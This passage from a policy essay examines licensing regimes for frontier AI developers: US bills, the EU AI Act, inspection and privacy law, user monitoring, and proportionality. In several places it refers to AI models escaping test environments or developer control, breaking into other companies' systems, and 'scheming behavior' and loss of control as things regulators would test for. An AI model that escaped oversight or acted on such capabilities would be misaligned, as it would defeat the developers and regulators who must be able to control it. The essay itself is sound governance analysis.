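Because a developer must meet both financial tests, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI and sold nothing would not count as a large developer. It would have to report serious safety incidents, but not publish a safety plan or hire an auditor. It would have to publish a report on a model only if it offered that model to others. A company that kept its powerful AI private would therefore have some of the lightest duties, although outsiders would know least about it. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 avoids this problem by covering any developer of very large models that passes *either* a revenue test or a spending test.

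A model's capabilities would be the most direct trigger for requiring a licence, but a regulator can't test them until the model exists, which is too late for a decision about training. Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting with computing power and refining the definition over time, and they admit that their own definition is not precise enough for a law. Their definition also excludes specialised models, which they would leave to more targeted rules. Some of these models are dangerous and cheap. In one experiment they cite, researchers asked a drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

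A regulator could sensibly use computing power or spending to decide who must apply for a licence, and capability tests to decide the licence's conditions. A company whose model turned out to be weak could then get its licence quickly.

### What the bills and laws do

Few of the measures that legislators have proposed or passed would require frontier AI developers to get a licence in the strict sense. The table lists the main measures.

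| Measure | What the developer must do | Who can stop a model | What happens if the developer shows nothing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Submit the model to Energy Department tests | Nobody, on the basis of the test results alone | It may not release the model, and faces daily fines | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish and follow a safety plan; the largest developers must also admit a licensed verifier | The commerce secretary, who must justify the order | Fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation | In committee; revision under way |
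| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut the system down, and report incidents | The Department of Homeland Security, after an incident | Fines of up to $2 million a day | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Test models, publish safety plans and admit outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The model stays available unless the judge halts it | Private draft |
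| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, and report on models and incidents | Nobody, under this law | Fines of up to $1 million for each violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, and register with the state | Nobody, under this law | Fines | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

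In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 is milder, and would create a testing programme at the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The tests would assess the likelihood of events such as loss of control, attacks on infrastructure and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, but the model would not have to pass. They would therefore bear a strong burden of production but no burden of persuasion, which would work better against withheld opacity than intrinsic opacity.

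The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to register but does not license them. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers only matters such as the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the government cannot refuse it on the ground that a model is dangerous.

The bill does license auditors, which it calls "independent verification organizations". To get a licence, an auditor would have to show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. Each very large developer would have to hire a licensed auditor and give it access to records, staff and systems, including those for models used only inside the company. The auditor would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were good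 enough for each model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

If the verifier finds the developer's precautions inadequate, it recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has a week to give its opinion of the response, and the developer must send that opinion to the government. The bill sets no specific penalty for a developer that submits all the paperwork on time but continues with inadequate precautions, although later regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

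To stop the model, the commerce secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. So the developer would bear the burden of production, but the state would bear the burden of persuasion for stopping a model. This is close to how American law has treated most existing chemicals.

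The bill would neither license frontier developers nor let states do so. It bars states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including any requirement related to catastrophic risk that developers obtain certification or "other approval" before training or releasing a model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the clause is aimed at laws like those of California and New York, and at Illinois's SB 315, which it describes as closely related.

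By September, three Republicans and three Democrats had sponsored the bill (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In November Trahan, its lead Democratic sponsor, published an outline of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws, so a state could presumably still adopt a stricter system. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original bill, had not agreed to the changes. Trahan may go ahead without him, since Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027.

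The AI Kill Switch Act was a more direct response to the Hugging Face breach. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Developers would have to maintain the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their AI systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Defying an emergency order could cost a developer $20 million a day.

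However, the bill probably would not cover a breach like the one that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident must occur outside "structured testing" and involve a system the company offers to others. The July breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The system must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, where a company offers it to others, have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A company might therefore sell a new model for some time before the bill required it to be able to switch the model off.

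Apart from the duty to keep a kill switch, the bill relies on intervention after something has gone wrong. It might stop a small disaster from becoming a large one, but a developer would not have to show that its system was safe before using it. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its session ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. He is drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would let states adopt stricter rules.

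Anthropic's draft gives the state the narrowest power to stop a model. According to Baker Botts, it would require testing, safety plans and regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. But the government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on much the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend the model. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from arbitrary decisions, but it also leaves the model in use while the government gathers evidence, which is difficult if even the developer can't explain the model.

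The European Union's AI Act goes further than any American law in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, impose fines and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But the developer does not need permission to release the model, so the system is closer to European registration of chemicals than to the approval of drugs. From December 2027 at the earliest, an outside body will have to certify AI systems for some high-risk uses before they are sold, which is close to a product licence.

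The California and New York laws mainly require large developers to publish their precautions and follow them. This makes it riskier to lie about safety and lets the state enforce the precautions developers have published. A developer with a weak plan can still comply by describing it accurately and carrying it out.

### Could a regulator run a licensing system?

Many critics accept that frontier AI could be dangerous but doubt that a licensing system would work. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and finds serious technical and institutional obstacles to each. A licensing body needs criteria for deciding which models are safe enough and staff who can apply them, and both are currently scarce.

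The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that whether a model is safe depends on how people use it. A model may write the same persuasive email for a shop and a fraudster, with no information about which one is sending it, so testing the model alone cannot settle whether it is safe to release.

This is a strong objection to a licence based only on a model's test results. It is much weaker against a company licence, because a regulator can also examine the conditions in which the model runs, including who has access, what tools the model can use and how the company watches for misuse. The Hugging Face incident also depended on these conditions, since the same models could not have reached another company's systems from a properly sealed environment.

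Salvador accepts that much of the necessary science is missing. Two other challenges he identifies are writing a complete list of requirements for release and designing reliable experiments to show that a model meets them. He therefore recommends that agencies, companies and researchers improve their tests now, so that an approval system could work later.

Another reply is to avoid putting any one test into law. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers that can improve their methods as the technology changes. This is probably better than having Congress choose a test, but the Commerce Department must still decide whether each verifier's methods are adequate, which requires much of the knowledge it hoped to get from the verifiers.

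The verifiers would also have to estimate risks that no existing test can measure. Two competent verifiers could easily differ tenfold on the chance of a catastrophe, which could decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model is likely to bring $50 billion of benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model meets the bill's standard. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails.

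Developers choose which verifier to hire, so competition might reward lenient verifiers. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest and by revoking the licence of a verifier that misses serious problems. It also largely protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, allowing them only for death or serious injury caused by a verifier's wilful misconduct. A careless verifier would therefore risk little more than losing its licence.

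Expertise is scarce partly because the developers employ so many of the people who have it. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first one able to take on a client. Writing the rules for those licences could take 180 days, so verification might not begin until about 18 months after the bill became law, or later if nobody qualified for a licence.

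Governments already have some staff to build on. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is a lot for a testing office, but only 3% of what a company must spend on AI over the same period to count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. Fees could pay for more staff, as they do at drug and nuclear regulators, but more money would not quickly produce experts who have never worked for the companies they review.

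The problem of outdated thresholds is easier to solve, because a legislature can let the regulator change them. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the computing threshold as large training runs became routine, but they could not lower it if developers found a way to build dangerous models with less computing. A licensing law should allow both changes, because dangerous models could otherwise fall below the threshold and escape the rules.

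Open-weight models are the hardest case, because withdrawing a licence does not recall copies already downloaded, and anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards. An emergency order under the proposed FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. Anyone else who had downloaded the weights could keep using them. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, read strictly, might prevent a developer from publishing the weights of a covered model at all, since nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers.

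Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to stop powerful AI from spreading is a poor strategy. As training gets cheaper, more people can build a given model, so the state has to watch more of them to enforce the restriction. They prefer resilience, meaning better defences against whatever people do with AI. For example, a bank that fixes the flaws in its software is safer from hackers, whichever model they use.

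Supporters of licensing can agree with much of this and still want a check before the most capable weights become public. If a developer delays publication by a year, banks and software companies have a year to find and fix flaws with the same model or a similar one. The delay helps most when few other developers can match the model, and it stops helping once someone outside the state's reach publishes an equivalent. A licence for open weights would therefore be most useful at the frontier, and the regulator would need to relax it as similar models spread.

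## Inspection powers and the privacy of firms, employees and users

A regulator investigating how an AI model got out of its test environment might want to copy the developer's servers. The copy could include the developer's training methods, its engineers' private messages and its customers' conversations about divorces and illnesses.

The company created the hazard, and under premise 2 it has a duty to show other people that the risk is acceptable. Its engineers chose to work there, and a few of them could steal or sabotage a model, but they did not agree to give up their private lives. Most customers do not add to the danger and may not know about it. Under the general principle, the state therefore has its strongest claim to the company's own secrets, and it needs a further reason to intrude on the privacy of staff or customers.

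### When an inspector needs a warrant

In September 1975, a federal safety inspector visited an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The manager, Bill Barlow, asked whether the inspector had a search warrant. The inspector did not, so Barlow refused to let him into the area where employees worked.

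In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Barlow, holding that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes. But the warrant the Court required is easy to get, because an inspector needs only a reasonable standard for choosing the business, not evidence that it has broken a rule. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspector can arrive unannounced.

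The Court recognised an exception for "closely regulated" trades such as selling liquor or guns, because anyone who enters one knows that close supervision comes with it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) set the conditions for using this exception. Five police officers had walked into a Brooklyn junkyard, asked for a licence and records that the owner did not have, and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search. It said that inspecting such a business without a warrant is reasonable if:

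- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business;
- inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work; and
- the law does the job of a warrant, by telling owners what inspections to expect and limiting their time, place and scope.

Justice Brennan dissented, complaining that the majority had found close regulation in "the barest of administrative schemes". New York's highest court later rejected the exception under the state constitution, according to a note on the *Burger* case.

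The U.S. Supreme Court was stricter in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and a hotelier who refused could be jailed for six months. The Court struck this down by five votes to four because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. It said it had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not belong with them, since they are "not intrinsically dangerous" and follow much the same rules as other businesses. *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* reads the decision as narrowing the exception for closely regulated industries.

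Frontier AI developers probably would not fall within the warrant exception for closely regulated industries today, because they are not yet regulated closely enough under American law. A detailed licensing law could bring them within it, even though the industry is new. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the exception depends on how pervasive and regular the regulation is, and gave nuclear power as an example of a young industry that should not escape inspection merely because its rules were recent. This test is somewhat circular, since the state could reduce companies' privacy by regulating them more, but *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggests that the business must also be dangerous in itself.

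If frontier AI did qualify, the state could easily show a substantial interest in preventing large cyberattacks or biological weapons, but necessity would be harder to show. Surprise matters for things a company can change in minutes, such as whether a test environment is connected to the internet. It matters much less for old test results, which the state can order the company to preserve and could then obtain by subpoena, a written demand that the company can challenge before it complies. To satisfy the last condition, the law would have to specify roughly how often inspectors will come, which systems they may examine and what they may copy, so a power to search any system at any time would probably fail.

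Because a warrant under *Barlow's* is easy to get, a licensing law would lose little by requiring one whenever a company objects to an inspection. Reactor operators have much less privacy. They must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors an office and the same immediate access that regular employees have, and their staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

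European human rights law is similar. In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), police had searched a lawyer's office to find out who had written an insulting letter to a judge. The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to respect for private life and the home can cover business premises, although states may have more freedom to interfere there than in a house. *Colas Est v. France* (2002) extended this protection to companies. French officials investigating price-fixing among road builders had raided 56 firms at once and taken thousands of documents without a judge's permission. The Court objected that the officials alone decided how many inspections to make and how far each would go. It has since accepted that a thorough court review afterwards can make up for the lack of a warrant.

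### Secrets as the price of a licence

After an inspection, the state may want to publish what it learned or use it to judge a competitor's product. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto tried to stop the EPA from doing either with its pesticide data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on studies of the health, safety and environmental effects of its products.

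The Court agreed that trade secrets are property, so the government must pay if it takes them. But whether the government had taken them depended on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted them. From October 1978, the law allowed the EPA to disclose safety data. A company that knew this and still applied for a registration had accepted the terms, so the EPA owed it nothing. The EPA also owed nothing for data submitted before October 1972, because the law at that time did not guarantee confidentiality. Between those dates, the law guaranteed protection for data that a company had marked as trade secrets, so disclosing them might require compensation.

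A licensing law for AI should state from the start what the regulator will publish. A developer that submitted test results afterwards would be accepting publication under those terms as a condition of its licence. Results it had already given officials under an express promise of secrecy would have stronger protection against disclosure.

The Court has since limited this reasoning. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers, like Monsanto, had to accept its conditions for entering a market. Chief Justice Roberts rejected the comparison because raisins are "a healthy snack", not dangerous pesticides. A state that relies on *Monsanto* therefore has its strongest case when it demands information about the hazard itself, such as the results of a test for cyberattack capability. It would have a weaker case for publishing a developer's whole training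 method.

American courts have held since 1906 that corporations have no right against self-incrimination, so a company cannot refuse to hand over documents because they would incriminate it. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate him personally, though he can still refuse to answer questions. EU competition law protects companies a little more. They must supply facts and documents, but they need not answer a question if the answer would admit an infringement.

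These rules create a problem when important information isn't written down. Suppose an engineer switched off a safeguard shortly before a model escaped. She may be the only person who knows why, and she has good reason to keep quiet if she could be prosecuted. The state can promise not to use her answers against her, which makes it harder to prosecute her but may prevent another escape. If she still refuses to answer, it would be unfair to hold her silence against a company that has handed over all the information it has.

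### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act gives the Commission two main ways to investigate a general-purpose model. One is Article 91, which lets it demand the developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for misleading or incomplete answers.

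If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent experts. The panel has 60 members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Office may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Neither article gives officials the power to enter the company's premises.

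The Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026, a few weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The other set, sent before any penalty, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

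There is some confusion about whether companies had to answer. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for certain AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request. But these requests concerned models rather than systems, and Mondaq describes Article 91 requests as legally binding, so a developer would be unwise to ignore one because of its title.

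Campaigners want the Commission to go further while the regime is new. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind an open letter, said the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted regulators to focus on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

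A request for documents intrudes less on the privacy of staff and customers than seizing a server, because the company can remove names before it replies. But the company also chooses what to send, so requests work less well against a developer that is hiding something. Employees can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report what their company left out.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator who works among a company's staff can notice things that nobody puts in a report, such as a test that the team keeps postponing. Because the company consents, no warrant is needed. But a company that has only made a pledge can restrict or end an evaluator's access, whereas an NRC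 inspector has a legal right to be at a reactor.

Evaluators need more access than ordinary customers have. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss a lot. Evaluators might need a version of the model without safeguards, to find out what it could do if the safeguards failed. They might also need to read its chain of thought, retrain it to see how easily its behaviour changes, or examine its internal calculations.

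None of this requires giving her a copy of the weights. The model can stay on the company's servers while she sends in her analysis programs and takes away only the results. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, so that the weights fill a terabyte (10¹² bytes). If her connection can send out only a megabyte (10⁶ bytes) a day, copying the weights would take

10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ days,

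or about 2,700 years. A megabyte still leaves room for roughly 150,000 words of findings. At a gigabyte a day, copying the weights would take less than three years, so the limit has to be strict.

A limit like this does little to protect smaller secrets. An evaluator could describe a valuable training technique in a page, or remember it. To protect those secrets, the company has to rely on older methods, such as background checks, confidentiality agreements, a reading room without phones and a ban on working for a competitor soon afterwards. The company will also want to decide which files are too sensitive to show the evaluator, and a developer with something to hide could abuse that power. A regulator or another neutral body should settle disputes over what to withhold.

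### Vetting the staff

Anyone who wants to enter the protected area of an American nuclear plant without an escort must let the operator check their criminal record, credit history, past jobs and reputation, and must take a psychological assessment. Supervisors then watch for worrying changes in behaviour. The operator also tests workers for drugs and alcohol at random, and must carry out at least one test a year for every two workers covered. At that minimum rate, if names are picked independently each time, a worker has about a 39% chance of at least one random test in a year and a 92% chance in five years.

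In American law, whether the state may require drug tests without suspecting a particular person depends partly on its reason for testing. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld such tests for railway workers after serious accidents because an impaired worker can cause a disaster before anyone notices the impairment. In 1997 it struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for certain state offices to pass a drug test, because the state could not point to any real danger that the test would prevent.

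*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) suggests that an AI licence could require programmes against "insider threats", meaning employees who might leak or steal a model. Background checks seem reasonable for the small number of people who can copy the model's weights or switch off the monitoring. Random drug tests are harder to justify, because most AI researchers don't have to respond to an alarm within minutes, as a reactor operator might.

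A company can often reduce the danger without learning anything about its employees' private lives. It could require two people to approve any transfer of the weights, and keep a record of who opened which files. These measures also help protect against an employee with a clean background who has just accepted a bribe.

Monitoring staff more closely could make a developer less transparent. An engineer who finds that her employer is hiding test results will be less likely to tell a regulator if the company reads all her messages for security reasons. A licence that requires staff monitoring should therefore protect a confidential channel to the regulator and forbid the company from trying to identify the people who use it.

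### Monitoring users

Smith also suggests that licensed developers might have to monitor what goes into and comes out of their models. Monitoring could catch a user who asks for help with a biological weapon, but the company would have to scan everyone's conversations to find that user.

Suppose people have 500 million conversations with a model each day, and 50 of those conversations involve a serious attempt to build a weapon. If a program detects 99% of those attempts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent conversations, it will flag about 500,000 innocent conversations a day, and only about 1 in 10,000 flagged conversations will be dangerous. If a person spent two minutes on each, the company would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour days, and they would spend nearly all their time reading the private conversations of harmless people. A second program could narrow the list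 first, but it might also discard some real attempts.

Keeping conversations for longer helps to catch someone who spreads a project over several months, but it also makes more private material available to hackers and litigants. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers were suing it for copyright infringement. The order, which ended in September, affected users who had deleted their conversations and had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that made phone and internet companies retain records of nearly everyone's communications, partly because it covered people with no connection to serious crime.

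Users also have little chance to object. In *Patel* the hoteliers defended their own right to refuse the police, although the registers contained their guests' names, car registrations and card details. American law has traditionally given people little constitutional protection for information they give to a business. It is unclear how far a 2018 exception for records of a phone's movements extends to conversations with a chatbot. Users may therefore depend on the AI company to resist an excessive demand, and the company may be reluctant to do so if it needs the regulator's approval for its next model.

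A regulator can check that a company's monitoring works without reading anyone's conversations. It could invent a few thousand dangerous requests, send them to the model from ordinary accounts and count how many the company catches. It could also require the company to report how many conversations it flags and how many of those turn out to be harmless. Officials would then need to see a real user's conversation only when they had evidence about that user, and they could ask a judge for access.

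### Inspections between states

States have accepted intrusive inspections of their most secret sites, under rules that protect some of what the inspectors might see. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme partly at a complex they had been visiting. They had mainly been checking the nuclear material that Iraq declared. The Additional Protocol of 1997, now in force in more than 140 states, requires governments to report much more, including uranium mining and the manufacture of certain equipment. It also lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice but sometimes with two hours or less.

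The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state cannot refuse. The governing council can block an abusive request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997, probably in part because a request amounts to a public accusation and could embarrass the accuser if inspectors found nothing. Routine inspections avoid this problem, which is a good reason for an AI regulator to visit every licensed developer on a regular schedule.

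Both treaties allow "managed access". A chemical company may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers or let inspectors enter a few rooms chosen at random instead of all of them. If it withholds something, its government must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. An AI developer could similarly withhold a training technique but run the inspectors' tests on the resulting model. Even these treaties did not override the rule in *Barlow's*. When the US Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty, it insisted that inspectors obtain a warrant if a site's owner refused them entry.

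### Could a technology justify monitoring everyone?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a much more extreme possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Governments could not control glass, metal and batteries. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 of them. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss 80.

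Bostrom argues that if such a technology appeared, civilisation might survive only with extremely effective policing and stronger global government. He describes a "freedom tag" that everybody would have to wear, with cameras and microphones connected to computers that would alert a human officer if the wearer seemed to be making a weapon. He does not claim that such a technology exists or that governments should issue the tags now. He also warns that merely building the system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could use it for repression.

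Critics consider that risk at least as serious as the one the system is meant to prevent. Before Bostrom's paper, the economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that better surveillance and a world government would both make a permanent dictatorship more likely. Dictatorships have often fallen because of internal revolt or competition from freer countries, and a worldwide regime that watched everybody might face neither. The economist Robin Hanson objects that one bad decision by a world government could destroy everyone. Some of the people who operate the cameras might also be dangerous.

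Bostrom's reasoning is valid for his imagined weapon, but most dangerous technologies have some bottleneck that is easier to watch than the whole population. For frontier AI, it is the few companies that can train the most capable models. If one of them published the weights of a model that could help anyone kill millions, governments would feel much more pressure to watch ordinary people's computers. Strict inspection of these companies may therefore protect everyone else's privacy. Bostrom's argument does not support monitoring everyone while governments can still inspect a few developers instead.

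His argument also does not depend on anyone's failure to disclose. A developer that hides its test results weakens its claim to secrecy, because it chose to hide them and other people bear the risk, but its customers made no such choice. If the company refuses to show that it can detect misuse, the state can restrict the model or suspend the service, but the refusal is not evidence against any particular customer and does not entitle officials to read customers' conversations. Likewise, the state should need evidence about an engineer with no access to the weights before it searches her messages, however little her employer has disclosed.

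Intrinsic opacity makes crossing this line more tempting. Records of everyone who uses a model would mostly provide information about the users, but they may look like a substitute for understanding the model when nobody can explain what it will do. Limiting what the model can do until its developer has better evidence would somewhat inconvenience customers, but would leave the main burden on the developer.

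## Proportionality: how much intervention the doubt can justify

When a developer cannot show that its AI model is safe, the state could order it to hand over its test results, or it could shut the model down. Premise 5 requires the state to choose a measure in proportion to the danger. Courts in Canada, Germany and many other countries test proportionality by asking four questions about any measure that restricts a right. Suppose a government wants to suspend a model that may be able to break into banks' computers.

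1. *Legitimate aim.* Is the purpose proper and important? Protecting the banks' customers is, but helping a rival AI company is not.
2. *Suitability.* Would the measure help? A suspension would work if the model runs only on the developer's servers. It would do little if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights.
3. *Necessity.* Would something milder work about as well? If the developer could reliably block hacking requests, the government should not take the model away from everyone.
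4. *Balance.* Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the developer and its users? Perhaps not, if hospitals rely on the model and the banks can fix their software within a week.

### The drug law that failed the test

The Canadian version of the test comes from a case about a law that reversed the burden of proof. LawNow recounts that police found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash. Under the Narcotic Control Act, once prosecutors proved possession, the court had to presume that he meant to sell the drug unless he proved otherwise. He faced up to life in prison.

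The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the rule that presumed anyone possessing drugs to be a dealer in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). The judges accepted that curbing drug trafficking was important enough to justify limiting a right, but they found that the law failed on suitability, which Canadian courts call "rational connection". Someone with a tiny amount of a drug may well intend to use it himself, so possession alone is no reason to presume that he is a dealer.

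*R. v. Oakes* also put the burden of justifying a restriction on whoever defends it, usually the government. The government needs "cogent and persuasive" evidence of what would happen with and without the restriction, and the court will want to know what alternatives lawmakers had. The civil standard of proof applies, but the judges wanted "a very high degree of probability" because a constitutional right was at stake.

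A company applying for a licence is not accused of a crime, so the presumption of innocence doesn't protect it and *Oakes* does not rule out premise 2. But *Oakes* does suggest that if a state requires a developer to prove its model is safe, the state must prove that this requirement is reasonable. Presuming that a model is dangerous because its developer withheld one minor document would have much the same flaw as the Canadian drug law.

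The judges also discussed narrower presumptions that other courts and tribunals had allowed. The European Commission of Human Rights had accepted a British rule that presumed a man living with a prostitute was knowingly living on her earnings. He could rebut the presumption by proving otherwise, and prosecutors could hardly ever have obtained direct evidence. By the same reasoning, a state can more easily defend reversing the burden of proof if the presumption is narrow, the developer can rebut it, and only the developer has the evidence.

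Canadian courts later became more lenient. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, reason and logic may be enough to establish a "reasonable apprehension of harm" if scientific evidence is inconclusive or impossible to obtain. The government should explain why it did not choose a milder measure, but it does not have to accept one that would be less effective. The Supreme Court has only once rejected a measure on the balancing question after it had passed the other three.

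An AI company might struggle to use this test in Canada, because the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, unlike the European Union's charter, does not protect property or the freedom to run a business.

### Acting before there is proof

In December 1998 the EU's Council of national ministers banned four antibiotics that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The same antibiotics could treat infections in people, and the Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to humans. Pfizer, the world's only maker of virginiamycin, one of the four, challenged the ban in court.

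The science was unsettled. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin in feed, but the EU's scientific committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and said the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could spread. The committee replied that the study contained nothing new.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that the authorities did not have to prove that the danger was real or wait until people fell ill, but they could not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". They first had to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. They could then depart from the committee's opinion if they gave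 reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

The court left politicians to decide how much risk society should accept, because scientists have no democratic mandate to do so. It also noted that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible, which is a good reason to act early.

If a model has already broken into real companies' systems during a test, a regulator's concern about it rests on much more than conjecture. A ban on a translation app because someone imagined it seizing power would rest only on conjecture. The hard cases are those where tests reveal a dangerous ability but nobody knows whether the model would use it.

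*Pfizer* does not settle what happens when a developer prevents a thorough assessment by withholding its files, because that dispute was about research nobody had done. A sensible reading is that the state must do the best assessment it can without the files. Otherwise a developer could block any precaution by withholding them.

### American courts ask for less

The US Constitution has no general proportionality test for economic rules. Since the late 1930s, the Supreme Court has required only that such rules have a rational basis. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from putting old lenses into new frames without a prescription, while accepting that the law might be wasteful in many cases.

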